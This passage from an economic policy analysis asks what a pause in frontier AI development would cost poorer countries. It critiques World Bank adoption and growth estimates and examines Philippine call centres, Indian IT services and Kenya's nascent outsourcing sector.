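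If ChatGPT spreads as the internet did, the share of people who use it in poorer countries would rise more than tenfold by 2035, but the gap with rich countries would widen from 24 to 46 percentage points. If poorer countries instead catch up fully by 2055, their share would rise nearly twentyfold by 2035.

The World Bank concludes from this that the speed of adoption matters far more than technical progress, which raises exposure only fourfold. That may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Exposure is an upper limit on what AI could do at work, while adoption is a count of people who have used one product for any purpose. Adoption can also multiply easily because it starts close to zero.

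In the World Bank's catch-up scenario, adoption rises in a straight line to 95% in 2055. A nearly twentyfold rise by 2035 implies that adoption starts at about 1.7% and reaches about 33%. The starting figure comes from web traffic data compiled by Liu, Huang and Wang. *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) lists the data as ending in May 2025. Microsoft put adoption in the Global South at 13.1% in the first half of 2025. From that starting point, a straight line to the same 2055 level would reach about 40% by 2035, a threefold rise. The two figures cover different populations, but the twentyfold rise clearly depends on the measure used.

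The fourfold rise in exposure is just as sensitive to the starting estimate. A fourfold rise to just over 50% of jobs implies that about 13% are exposed now. The World Bank's separate estimates for generative AI add up to 20.7%, and from that starting point exposure would grow about two and a half times.

The chart also does not match the note describing it. In the catch-up scenario, the chart shows a gap of 7 points between rich and poorer countries in 2035, but a straight line from a 24-point gap in 2025 to none in 2055 would leave 16 points.

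The World Bank's scenarios treat adoption as independent of frontier progress, which is a more serious problem for judging a pause. People adopt a tool partly because it is cheap and works well. A model that understood spoken Hausa, or cost a tenth as much to run, would attract users who have no reason to try today's models. Some of the gain the Bank credits to adoption would therefore depend on technical progress.

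Other evidence better supports its emphasis on adoption. Economists estimate gains for the whole economy by combining the saving on each task with the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, which depends on both exposure and adoption. Using this method, the World Bank attributes two-thirds of the difference in expected gains between rich and poorer countries to poorer countries' lower adoption and one-third to their lower exposure.

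### What a year of delay could cost

The World Bank's estimates give a rough limit on how much economic growth a pause could prevent. Without AI, the Bank expects potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain, to average 4.1% a year in emerging and developing economies during the 2020s. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises this to 4.9%. The range is much wider in advanced economies, where the Bank expects 1.2% without AI, 1.3% in the least optimistic scenario and 3.6% in the most optimistic.

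If a pause removed all of AI's contribution to growth for one year, output in a developing economy would be about 0.8% lower than otherwise until the country caught up. In a country with an income of $2,500 per person, that is about $19 per person in each later year. A three-year pause would lower output by 2.3%, or about $57 per person. An advanced economy would lose three times as much growth, at 2.4 percentage points a year.

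A frontier pause would probably cost well below this, because the calculation uses the most optimistic scenario and assumes that the pause stops people from using AI that already exists. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu used the same general method to estimate a total productivity gain of only 0.66% over ten years for the United States.

Still, 0.8% is a limit only within these estimates, which assume adoption stays near its current rate. Wider use or AI that does manual work would raise the gain. The 4.9% is also an average for the decade. If the whole boost came in the seven years from 2023, it would be about 1.1 points a year. GDP leaves out much of the value of a correct diagnosis or a child learning to read.

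A World Bank simulation for Poland seems to strengthen the case against delay. The model divides production into physical work, done by people and machines, and cognitive work, done by people and AI. AI can replace people in some cognitive tasks and make them more productive in others. In the simulation, adopting AI raises Poland's GDP above its expected path, and adopting it late permanently loses some of the gains.

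But the simulation models a delay in Poland's adoption of AI, which is different from a pause at the frontier. A Polish firm that waits three years to install available software loses three years of its benefits. If the frontier pauses for three years, the firm can still install today's software and loses only the improvements that would have followed. Poland is also a high-income country by the World Bank's classification, with more of the office work that AI affects than most lower-income countries have. The result supports helping firms adopt existing AI more than it supports opposing a pause.

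### What a pause would delay

Under the World Bank's rules for exposure, about 28% of occupations must be exposed at the start of the advanced scenario for 75% to be exposed by 2035. If a three-year pause stopped new occupations from becoming exposed and progress then resumed at its old rate, the 2035 figure would be 66% instead of 75%. In the moderate scenario, it would be 40% instead of 44%. Most of the growth in adoption could continue during the pause with existing models, as long as the pause allowed their use.

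How much a pause delays the benefits depends on what is holding a country back. Comin and Mestieri assume in their model that a country always stays the same number of years behind the newest version of a technology, so a three-year pause would delay every improvement by three years. But if a school gets reliable power only in 2034, a pause from 2027 to 2030 does not change when it can start using an AI tutor, though the tutor may be less capable than it would have been.

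Longer waits for local benefits also make the losses from a pause count for less today. In the earlier invented example, where those benefits began after 8 years, a pause was worthwhile if its yearly benefit was less than 1.34 times the yearly loss. The threshold rises to 1.80 with a wait of 14 years, the average lag for personal computers and mobile phones, and falls to 1.22 with a wait of 6 years, the average for the internet. These lags measure when a technology arrives, and widespread use comes later. So 8 years is not an obviously pessimistic guess for the poorest countries, even though ChatGPT reached them quickly.

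Frontier AI affects poorer countries most strongly through the price and quality of the tools they can afford. The World Bank's blog post says that smaller, cheaper models are approaching frontier performance, but it gives no figures for how fast prices are falling or how far behind these models are. Developers often train small models on the output of large ones, so a long pause would stop some of this improvement. But engineers would still find cheaper ways to run existing models, and chips would still improve unless the pause covered them too.

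A slowdown could let open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up with the best closed models. Suppose they trail by a year, and training above a certain size is banned for three years. Open-weight developers could reach the limit after one year, and for the other two a clinic in Malawi could download a model as good as any that a hospital in Boston could buy. This would happen only if the rules allowed open release and the developers had enough chips.

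For poorer countries, the largest potential loss from a long halt is in how well AI handles their languages. The World Bank reports that even the largest models perform far worse in African languages than in English or French. It recommends adapting models to particular languages, which depends more on local data and public money than on a new frontier model. Public money is needed because speakers of those languages often cannot pay enough to attract a commercial developer. A pause would not prevent this work, but developers would be adapting older models than they would without one.

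## Call centres in the Philippines

Chatbots fluent enough to deal with customers have existed since late 2022, and Philippine call centres have added staff every year since. The industry is a good test of how long jobs can last after it becomes possible to automate them, and of what a country does with the extra time.

The industry calls itself IT-BPM (information technology and business process management) and includes accounting, transcription, software and animation as well as call centres. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan cites the industry's own figures of about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion of revenue in 2025. About 1.68 million of the workers are in call centres and related services. *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025), an IMF working paper by economists at the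 Philippine central bank and the IMF, attributes 70% of the business to North America and puts 2023 revenue at 7–8% of GDP, nearly as much as Filipinos abroad send home.

The industry employs only about 3.4% of the labour force, but these are formal jobs, and many young Filipinos start their careers in them. Nearshore Americas, a trade publication, estimates that the jobs pay roughly ₱440,000 ($7,800) a year.

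### The work AI can take over

AI can already do much of the routine work, such as answering common questions, transcribing recordings, entering data and compiling reports on agents' performance. Handling a disputed bill is harder to automate, because someone has to decide whether to make an exception and have the authority to refund the money.

Cucio and Hennig scored every occupation in the October 2022 labour force survey on how much its tasks overlap with AI's abilities, and on how much its working conditions, such as responsibility for serious errors, favour keeping a person in the job. They class about a third of Filipino workers as highly exposed to AI. AI would probably do more to help than to replace 61% of those workers, which leaves 14% of the workforce at risk. Outsourcing has the highest share of jobs at risk of any sector. But "high" exposure only means a score above the median,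 so the 14% are in jobs that rank as vulnerable relative to other jobs, and software can't necessarily do them today.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, reports in *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026) that 28.1% of Philippine workers have more than minimal exposure to generative AI, but only 3.9% of adult workers and 4.6% of those aged 15 to 24 are in the most exposed group. Women are three to four times as likely as men to be in that group.

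In 2017 the ILO estimated that 89% of Philippine outsourcing workers were at high risk of automation. Eight years later the industry was still adding jobs, which is a reason for caution about such forecasts.

### Jobs and revenue since 2022

The industry's job growth slowed from about 135,000 new jobs in 2024 to about 70,000 in 2025. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that employment grew by 8.2% in 2023 and is forecast to grow by 3.6% in 2026. Call centres grew by 4% in 2025, from 1.62 million workers to 1.68 million, and their association expects 1.73 million in 2026 (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*).

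In July 2026 the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), the industry's main lobby, cut the 2028 targets it had set in 2022. *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) reports the new range. The table compares it with the old target and recent industry figures, including the 2024 estimate in Newsbytes.PH's *Amid AI onslaught, BPO group calls on PH gov't to upskill workforce*.

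| Year | Jobs | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.70 million | $35.5 billion | $20,900 |
| 2024 | 1.82 million | $38.0 billion | $20,900 |
| 2025 | 1.89 million | $40.3 billion | $21,300 |
| 2028, target from 2022 | 2.50 million | $59.0 billion | $23,600 |
| 2028, new high scenario | 2.14 million | $50.5 billion | $23,600 |
| 2028, new low scenario | 1.85 million | $43.3 billion | $23,400 |

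In the low scenario, revenue grows by 7% over three years while the workforce shrinks by 40,000. If jobs first grow by 3.6% in 2026, as forecast, the industry would have to lose about 110,000 jobs over the following two years to match this scenario.

IBPAP now stresses AI skills over headcount, which its then president, Jack Madrid, called a shift "from capacity to capability". Its targets do not show such a shift, because revenue per worker in 2028 is almost the same in the old target and both new scenarios. IBPAP has mainly cut the amount of work it expects the country to win. The industry outside call centres brings in about $30,000 per worker, compared with $20,000 inside them, but has only about 210,000 jobs.

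Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects an unrealistic goal. The industry would have had to grow by 9.6% a year from 2025 to reach 2.5 million workers by 2028, while the new high scenario requires about 4%. According to Desiderio (2026), in *IT-BPM industry sees revenue exceeding $50 billion by 2028*, IBPAP is optimistic that revenue will pass $50 billion by 2028 but says the supply of skilled workers and the ease of doing business need attention.

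All these figures come from the industry, and the official count is much lower. The Philippine Statistics Authority counted 849,058 workers in its annual business survey for 2021, which the Asian Productivity Organization's *AI in the Philippine Information Technology and Business Process Management Sector* (2025) treats as the closest official measure. The industry's figures imply about 1.57 million in 2022, and the workforce can't have grown by 85% in a year. The two counts probably use different definitions of the industry. A bank's own support centre, for example, might count as banking in one and outsourcing in the other. The 2021 survey is also too old to show whether the reported growth since ChatGPT is real.

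Other research finds little overall harm to workers so far. The ILO sees no large-scale job losses from generative AI in Southeast Asia. Economists who compared Philippine occupations between 2019 and 2024 also found no significant overall link between exposure to AI and job growth. But real wages grew more slowly in exposed occupations. In occupations where AI does little to help workers, greater exposure was also associated with slower job growth and a higher risk of unemployment.

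### Hiring at the entry level

A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave, which affects beginners first. No one has published figures on Philippine outsourcing employment by age, so the evidence for this effect there is indirect.

Some of the evidence is reassuring. Call-centre and customer-service jobs were still the largest group of listings on the recruitment site Jobstreet in early 2026, at 13.9%, according to the Manila Bulletin (2026). PIDS, a Philippine government think tank, reports that only 6% of firms surveyed in a labour department study said they had cut staff because of AI. But that figure would not necessarily include firms that had frozen hiring.

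A columnist in The Manila Times (2026) interviewed a worker who had spent more than a decade at a large outsourcing firm. From about 2022 the firm automated its performance reports, stopped hiring from outside and moved people between departments. By 2025 it had eliminated half of his department. It recorded the job cuts as redundancies, and he said no company would write "due to AI" on the official form. Paul Quintos, a professor at the University of the Philippines, says in People Matters' *Generative AI puts Philippines BPO jobs under pressure* that some employers may instead blame AI for cuts caused by weak demand.

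Philippine law also lets employers put staff on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without ending their employment. Ammachchi reports that, according to unions, thousands of outsourcing workers are on floating status. The industry's headcount may still include these workers.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that firms are hiring fewer beginners. The ILO finds slower growth or falling employment among young Southeast Asians in some highly exposed jobs, though no marked rise in youth unemployment. In the United States, Punongbayan notes, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations has lagged behind that of their peers, largely because firms hire fewer of them. The Philippines has about 850,000 new graduates a year, so even a modest fall in hiring could affect many people who have never worked in a call centre and so would not be counted among its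 job losses.

### Why the jobs have lasted

Demand for customer support can grow when it becomes cheaper. Punongbayan cites a study in which agents with AI assistance resolved 15% more problems an hour, and beginners gained most. A firm with the same number of problems to resolve would need 13% fewer agents. The number of jobs therefore stays the same only if the amount of work grows by 15%, either because companies offer more support or because they move it from more expensive call centres abroad. Philippine centres have gained from such moves for decades. But if software becomes cheaper than an agent in Manila, low wages will no longer attract this work.

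How clients pay also affects how quickly call centres automate. A call centre that is paid by the hour and automates a third of its work can bill about a third less, so it has little reason to hurry. According to Ammachchi, clients increasingly pay for results instead, in which case the call centre keeps some or all of the saving. Quintos says that foreign clients are also pressing Philippine firms to adopt AI, and that the firms must keep pace with competitors in countries such as India.

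Companies are also still testing the technology. More than two-thirds of IBPAP's members reportedly run AI pilot projects, but a pilot may handle few real customers. Madrid says firms have moved many affected employees into other roles.

Finally, software takes over the simple calls first, and these take up less of an agent's time. In a hypothetical centre that receives 60 simple calls of 5 minutes each and 40 hard calls of 15 minutes each, the simple calls take 300 minutes and the hard ones 600. Software that handles every simple call takes 60% of the calls but saves only a third of the agents' time. If it can later handle half of the hard calls, or 20% of all calls, it saves another 300 minutes.

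The early years of automation may be a poor guide to the later ones. Madrid expects AI agents to greatly speed up automation. In November 2026, Nasscom, India's software industry association, warned that AI could shrink the traditional call-centre market (Times of Oman, *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets*, 2026).

Philippine call centres also face a separate threat from American politics. To protect jobs in the United States, the bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill and proposals from the US communications regulator would discourage companies from sending this work abroad.

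### What the country did with four years

Even without a pause in AI development, the Philippines has had four years to prepare for automation, and its call-centre industry used them mostly to hire. It added about 190,000 workers between 2023 and 2025, who at $7,800 each earn about $1.5 billion a year. For a poor country, that is a large benefit from slow automation, even if nobody prepares.

Preparation for automation was smaller and came later. A 2024 law put workplace training under a single framework, and the government issued guidelines for it in 2025. Public money for mass retraining came in the second half of 2025, more than two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. The government committed ₱740 million (about $13 million) towards a goal of 340,000 trainees in three years, according to Malaya Business Insight's *IT-BPM to kickstart govt-approved P740M upskill plan in H2* (2025).

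If that were the only funding, it would come to about ₱2,200 ($39) per trainee, less than two days' pay for a typical outsourcing worker. According to Outsource Accelerator's *Philippines BPOs invest $25Mn in upskilling to combat AI threat*, firms spend about ₱1.4 billion a year on training. That is about ₱740 per worker. A call-centre workers' group disputes this and says companies have stopped training staff altogether.

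President Ferdinand Marcos aims to retrain 1 million outsourcing workers by 2028. That is about half the workforce as counted by IBPAP, the industry association, and more than the entire workforce in the official 2021 count. It is unclear how many people have finished a course. *さらなるサービス高度化を狙うフィリピン IT-BPM産業の成長戦略* (柏原, 2026), a policy brief from Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, reports that the government has not published detailed results. The brief also traces the shortage of advanced skills and the mismatch between courses and jobs back to the industry's 2016–2022 strategy. Time alone had not solved either problem before generative AI arrived. Leandro Aguirre, an official at the technology department, admits that the country is "a bit behind".

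Outsourcing firms have also spread beyond Manila. Genpact has opened a site in Bohol, an island about 630 kilometres away, and two smaller firms expect to create 400 jobs at Clark, north of the capital. These sites bring formal jobs to places that had few. But if they do the same routine work, they also expose towns with fewer other employers to the risk of automation. Local governments there may be little help, since PIDS found that most are poorly or only moderately ready to adopt AI themselves.

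The government still relies on outsourcing for jobs. In April 2026, Finance Secretary Frederick Go listed it first among the sectors he expected to provide jobs, which also included semiconductors (Philippine Department of Finance, *Sec. Frederick Go*, 2026).

### What a further delay would add

In another three years at the planned pace, the government could train 340,000 more people, or 18% of the industry's workforce. Training everyone would take about 17 years. More money would shorten that, and $13 million is small next to annual revenue of $40 billion, so time does not seem to be the main constraint. Training would also have to lead to jobs. Punongbayan asks "upskill into what?" and wants the government to judge its schemes by whether trainees find jobs, keep them and earn more.

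How much time a pause would give call centres depends on what is paused. A ban on training new models would leave today's models on sale. Their use is now slowed mostly by contracts, old computer systems and cautious managers, and those obstacles would keep weakening during the ban. A three-year ban would therefore probably give call centres less than three extra years. It would help most with the hard calls that today's models can't handle, which take up two-thirds of agents' time in the example above.

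In the Philippines, the best argument for delay is the wages that call-centre workers would earn in the meantime. The Philippine case gives less reason to hope that a government will use the time to build something new.

Uncertainty about a pause could hinder preparation. An agent who pays for a course in supervising AI systems recovers the cost only when employers need supervisors. If a pause might start next year, and might last one year or ten, she may do better to wait, and so may the college that would run the course. Madrid says weak demand and uncertainty over how businesses will use AI are already slowing decisions to invest in outsourcing. Punongbayan thinks the proposed American rules could lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect. Talk of a pause might also lead clients to postpone expansion.

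But much of the present uncertainty comes from AI's rapid progress, and a pause could reduce it if it had a fixed end date that people believed. An open-ended pause carries more risk. Even then, workers would have good reason to learn the tools that call centres already use, as long as the law did not restrict those tools.

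## India's software and IT services

India sells many of the same services as the Philippines, but on a larger scale and with more software. Its IT services industry employed 5.8 million people and exported $200 billion in 2025, according to Hanney and Kim (2026) in *Tomorrow’s AI Won’t Meet Today’s World*. That is about $34,000 of exports per worker, compared with $21,300 of revenue per worker in the Philippines. Policy Circle's *India’s outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom* cites a Nasscom forecast of $315 billion in revenue, including domestic sales, and about 6 million workers for the year to March 2026. Kapoor and Zutshi put the industry at around 7% of India's GDP.

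### How junior staff earned the revenue

Kapoor and Zutshi describe an original division of labour in which companies in the United States and other rich countries designed the systems, and India supplied cheaper workers to build and maintain them. An Indian firm typically staffs a project as a pyramid, with a few experienced people supervising many recent graduates who write routine code, run tests and answer support requests. When clients pay for hours worked, the firm earns more by adding graduates.

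Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has one leader and nine juniors. The leader costs the firm $40,000 a year, and the client pays $70,000 for her time. Each junior costs the firm $10,000, and the client pays $30,000 for each junior's time. The team brings in $340,000 and costs $130,000. The juniors account for $180,000 of the $210,000 difference.

Now coding tools let six juniors do the work of nine. A client that pays by the hour saves $90,000, and the firm's surplus falls to $150,000. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm keeps the saving and its surplus rises to $240,000, at least until the client asks for a lower price at renewal. Either way, the project needs three fewer juniors.

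*India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that Tech Mahindra told investors it was using more AI on fixed-price and outcome-based work. Its competitor HCLTech spoke of "AI-related deflation", the fall in prices as AI makes the work cheaper.

### Young workers before and after ChatGPT

Hanney and Kim looked for the effect on beginners in India's Periodic Labour Force Survey, which tracks employment and wages. They used a method called a triple difference. They took the change in employment among workers aged 15 to 24 in AI-exposed industries and subtracted the change among those aged 25 to 39 in the same industries. They calculated the same gap for industries that AI barely affects, and subtracted it from the gap in the exposed ones:

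$$\delta=(\Delta Y^{\text{young}}_{\text{exposed}}-\Delta Y^{\text{older}}_{\text{exposed}})-(\Delta Y^{\text{young}}_{\text{other}}-\Delta Y^{\text{older}}_{\text{other}})$$

Here ΔY is the change in a group's employment after ChatGPT's launch. The table works through an invented case.

| Invented example, change in employment | Young | Older | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-exposed industries | −10% | +4% | −14 points |
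| Other industries | −3% | +1% | −4 points |
| Triple difference | | | −10 points |

Comparing the two age groups within IT rules out a slump in software orders as the explanation, because a slump would hurt both. Comparing IT with unexposed industries rules out more young people staying in college, which would lower youth employment in every industry.

Hanney and Kim find that employment of entry-level IT workers in India has fallen since ChatGPT's launch. The American study they follow, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found a 19% relative decline in employment since 2022 among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed sectors. The size of the decline in India is harder to estimate because IT employs only about one Indian worker in a hundred, so a general survey includes few of its youngest staff.

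The triple difference could also overstate or understate AI's effect. Firms often cut graduate hiring first when orders are weak, and Indian IT has had several weak years, so some of the fall may have nothing to do with AI. But the method uses workers aged 25 to 39 as its comparison group, and if AI is reducing their employment too, it understates the damage. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, says layoffs exceed replacement hiring among people with five to twelve years' experience, particularly in manual testing, application maintenance and basic support (Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026)). Most of those people are probably in their late twenties or early thirties, and so in the comparison group.

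### Job postings in South Asia and elsewhere

The World Bank compared job postings at 196,202 South Asian firms before and after ChatGPT's release. It reports that postings fell 1.6% more at a firm at the 75th percentile of AI exposure than at one at the 25th percentile. The effect was larger at globally connected firms, such as the local affiliates of foreign multinationals, than at firms with no foreign customers.

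Some occupations have fared much worse, with monthly job listings falling by about 20% for the white-collar jobs that are most exposed to AI and that it can readily do instead of a person. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* compares listings for more and less exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, allowing for lasting differences between occupations and for monthly swings that affect them all. In the same data, the share of postings that involve AI rose from 2.9% to 6.5%. Jobs requiring AI skills pay nearly 30% more than other professional jobs, according to the World Bank (2025).

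A third comparison from the World Bank covers 84 economies, half of them high-income, from 2021 to 2025. In the high-income economies, postings for jobs that AI can easily take over fell clearly after ChatGPT's release. In the other half, the average fall was much smaller and not statistically significant.

These results are compatible. India ranks only 123rd of 149 countries in overall exposure to AI, as *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* points out, but IT holds far more than its share of the exposed jobs. If 5% of a country's postings were for easily replaced office jobs and those postings fell by 20%, total postings would fall by 1%, which a comparison across dozens of countries could easily miss. A result that is not statistically significant also does not rule out a real effect, particularly since the World Bank warns that its data do not fully represent poorer countries.

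The World Bank attributes the smaller effect in poorer countries to their slower adoption of AI. That makes sense for a bank in Lucknow that still employs clerks because it has not bought the software, but not for an Indian firm whose client in Chicago can adopt AI itself. Job postings fell more at globally connected firms, which is consistent with foreign clients' use of AI reducing demand for Indian workers. But multinationals' Indian offices also tend to adopt AI earlier than local firms, which could also explain the larger falls.

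Postings are also an imperfect measure of jobs. One advertisement can fill a hundred places, and large IT firms recruit thousands of graduates directly from college campuses. New firms may also hire some of the people older firms no longer want. CSAE's *AI and Services-Led Growth*, a study of Indian job adverts during an earlier wave of machine learning, found that AI displaced some skilled workers in the firms that adopted it but had little visible effect on employment across districts.

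### What the employers report

Surveys of employers give a milder picture. *AI and Jobs*, from the Delhi research institute ICRIER, surveyed 651 IT firms in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026. Hiring had slowed modestly across the industry, mostly at entry level, and demand had grown fastest in the occupations most exposed to AI. This may differ from the 20% fall in postings because the postings figure covers only exposed jobs that AI can readily replace, while ICRIER's exposed occupations include technical and analytical ones that AI may help more than replace. Employers may also be reluctant to tell a survey that they are cutting jobs.

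*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* uses the accounts of 13 listed IT firms from 2010 to 2025. Yearly net hiring fell from 8.3% to 3.1% at the more exposed firms and stayed close to 7.7% at the others. Because the sample has only 13 firms and 180 yearly observations, the estimates over the full period are imprecise, and one or two large firms could drive the result.

The latest company figures look better than the evidence above suggests. The five largest IT services firms added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 a year earlier, though the earlier total was low mainly because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) was laying off nearly 20,000. HCLTech reached a record headcount and hired 6,136 graduates in the September quarter, up from 1,056 in the June quarter, according to IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026).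 The table also uses figures from Business Standard's *TCS onboards 10,000 freshers in Q2 FY27; plans to hire on demand* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026).

| | TCS | Infosys | HCLTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, end of September 2026 | 598,056 | 332,542 | 230,339 |
| Change since end of June | +4,258 | +4,480 | +6,450 |
| Graduates hired, April to September | 24,000 | 8,000 | 7,192 |
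| Revenue growth over the year, constant currency | 2.8% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

Together with Wipro, which hired 1,000, these firms took on about 40,000 graduates in six months. Since the five largest firms added only 16,055 employees overall, departures must have outnumbered experienced hires by at least 24,000. This doesn't prove that automation is the cause, because graduates always replace some of the people who quit. But it fits Sharma's account of a mid-career squeeze, and the graduate hiring is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms no longer want beginners.

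Weak orders could explain most of the slow hiring. Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight expects the five firms to add fewer than 30,000 to 40,000 people over the full year, the fewest in a decade, and says headcount still grows roughly in line with revenue. If AI were letting firms do more work with fewer people, revenue should be growing faster than headcount. But clients who know that AI has made the work cheaper also pay less for it, which slows revenue along with headcount.

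The World Bank (2026) found that South Asia's exports of outsourced back-office services surged as the industry adopted AI, while younger workers with upper-middle skill levels lost jobs.

### Forecasts for 2031

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published the best-known forecast in its October 2025 *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, produced with Nasscom and the consultancy BCG. In the foreword, NITI Aayog fellow Debjani Ghosh writes that by 2031 India could lose 1.5 million technology jobs or create up to 4 million.

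The body of the report gives a narrower range. It counts 7.5 to 8 million technology workers in 2023, including those in other industries, and expects 6 million by 2031 if India carries on as it is or 10 million if it acts. The higher figure would be a gain of 2 to 2.5 million. Customer service could go from 2–2.5 million workers to 1.8 million or 3.1 million. Together, the two gains come to at most 3.6 million. The foreword's 4 million equals the difference between 6 million and 10 million, so it may be a comparison of the good outcome with the bad one instead of with today.

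The forecasters assume that industry revenue grows 3–9% a year and that the price clients pay per full-time worker rises 5–8% a year, as AI makes each worker more productive and firms need fewer juniors. Headcount grows only when revenue grows faster than that price. If the price rises 6% a year from 2023, the industry would have 6.2 million workers in 2031 with 3% annual revenue growth and 9.7 million with 9% growth. These figures are close to the published ones, so the revenue assumption accounts for nearly all of the range.

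The report presents the two outcomes as a choice for India and recommends a national "AI Talent Mission" to secure the better one. Training might help Indian firms win more business, but clients abroad decide how much to spend. The expert council behind the report included executives from Infosys, Tech Mahindra, IBM and the call-centre company Teleperformance, whose companies would all benefit from public spending on training.

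Neither assumption looks right so far. In the year to September 2026, revenue grew by less than 3% at four of the five largest firms, and Infosys has cut its full-year forecast to 1–2%. But revenue per worker grew by only about 1% at Infosys and HCLTech, well below the 5–8% that NITI Aayog expected for prices. If revenue grows by 3% a year and revenue per worker by 1%, the industry would have about 9 million workers in 2031, much closer to the hopeful forecast than the gloomy one. Jobs are safe as long as AI raises output per worker slowly, and the case for slowing frontier AI depends on whether better models would raise it faster.

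### What a pause would still prevent

Programmers already have capable AI tools. BCG studied more than 35 pilot projects for NITI Aayog's report and found that AI raised productivity in software development by 10–20% overall, and by up to 50–60% for simple applications. Productivity rose by 15–25% in code generation, testing and documentation, and by 0–10% in working out what the client needs and deploying the finished software. It rose by less than 10% in running computer networks.

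Some people in the industry think the tools now save much more labor. In The Star's *The end of ‘easy’ IT jobs?* (2026), one interviewee says a firm that used to need ten people for coding now needs one who knows AI. This is a single account, probably of simple work, but BCG's pilots are more than a year old and coding tools have improved since.

As in the Philippines, a training ban would leave today's AI tools on sale, so the pressure on testing and support jobs would continue. NITI Aayog thinks AI could already replace a first-line support agent. The ban would mainly protect work that AI still does badly, such as understanding a client's business, installing new software without breaking the old, and keeping large systems running. These jobs employ more experienced people, so a pause would help project managers more than graduates looking for a first job in testing.

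A broader law could help the graduate too. If the ban in the Sanders–Casar bill turned out to cover the best coding tools, American companies would probably need more programmers in India while it lasted.

India seems unlikely to use the time well. NITI Aayog recommended its talent mission nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, and says existing schemes are scattered across ministries. One industry programme with Microsoft enrolled 1.86 million undergraduates in virtual internships, but few finish. NITI Aayog estimates that the supply of AI specialists is half of demand, and that supply is growing by 15% a year while demand grows by 25%. Even if a pause stopped demand from growing, supply would need about five years to catch up at 15% growth. More teachers and fewer scattered schemes would close the gap faster than a pause.

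### What Indian firms could lose

Unlike most Philippine call centres, India's largest IT firms also earn substantial revenue by selling AI. HCLTech's advanced AI services brought in $219 million in the September 2026 quarter, up 78% from a year earlier, and the company says it can offset falling prices elsewhere. TCS reports AI revenue at a rate of $3.1 billion a year, though firms define AI revenue differently (EconoTimes, *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth*, 2026). At the industry's average of about $52,000 of revenue per worker, $3.1 billion would support about 59,000 jobs, a tenth of TCS's workforce. The true number is probably lower, because AI work tends to bring in more revenue per worker.

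Sharma says hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering is growing by about 16% a year while IT hiring overall has fallen by 3%. She adds that people who lose traditional jobs may lack the skills for the new ones. A slowdown that reduced spending on AI would therefore hurt the part of the industry that is still growing, and the workers it protected would mostly be those in traditional jobs.

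The size of the loss would depend on whether the rules restricted training new models or releasing them. Much of this business consists of connecting existing models to clients' old computer systems, which could keep Indian firms busy for years under a training ban. NITI Aayog also notes that existing translation and accent-softening software is bringing customer-service work to India from more expensive countries. A restriction on release would be more dangerous because Indian firms mostly build on models developed abroad and could end up competing with American consultancies that had newer ones. Over a longer pause, clients would finish installing what was available, and the firms that had moved furthest into AI would have the least new work to sell.

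## Kenya and other late entrants to service exports

Kenya wants to build an outsourced services industry like those in India and the Philippines. The sector employs only about 36,000 people in Kenya, so AI can destroy few existing jobs there. But foreign demand for this work could shrink before the industry has grown much, closing one of the few routes to higher incomes for a country with little manufacturing. If slowing AI gives any country useful time to prepare, it should help countries in Kenya's position.

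### The development ladder

Most countries that have become rich did so by moving people from farms into factories. Suppose 100 farmers each produce $1,000 worth of goods a year. If 20 of them take factory jobs and produce $4,000 each, total output rises from $100,000 to $160,000. Exports let the shift continue, because foreign customers can buy far more shirts than the country's own farmers can. Firms win their first orders because their wages are low, and competition then forces them to improve. What they learn from making shirts helps them move on to more valuable goods. Economists call this path the development ladder, and Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China all followed it.

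Manufacturing also seems to depend less on good government than other industries do. According to *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, poorer countries have tended to catch up with the leaders in manufacturing productivity whatever the quality of their institutions, but since 1990 this has happened mostly in small pockets of formal firms. Hanney and Kim cite newer research that found manufacturers in the poorest countries have stayed far behind for 30 years.

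Dani Rodrik's *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016) describes a related problem. Britain, Sweden and Italy reached their highest share of factory jobs at incomes of around $14,000 per person, in 1990 dollars, while India and many African countries reached theirs at around $700. People there still leave farming, but many go into informal trade. If the 20 workers in the example each made $1,500 a year selling goods by the road, total output would rise only to $110,000.

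Services seemed to offer a second route to development once broadband was cheap. Customer support and software, like shirts, have foreign buyers who demand quality, and in 2021 the World Bank published a report on the promise of development led by services. Venkatesan (2026), in *The real choice confronting developing countries*, reports that Rodrik became a "manufacturing skeptic" and now also looks to services, but to those that most people in poor countries already work in, such as shops, hotels and restaurants. These jobs are hard to replace with foreign software, but they don't earn foreign currency, so local incomes limit how far they can grow.

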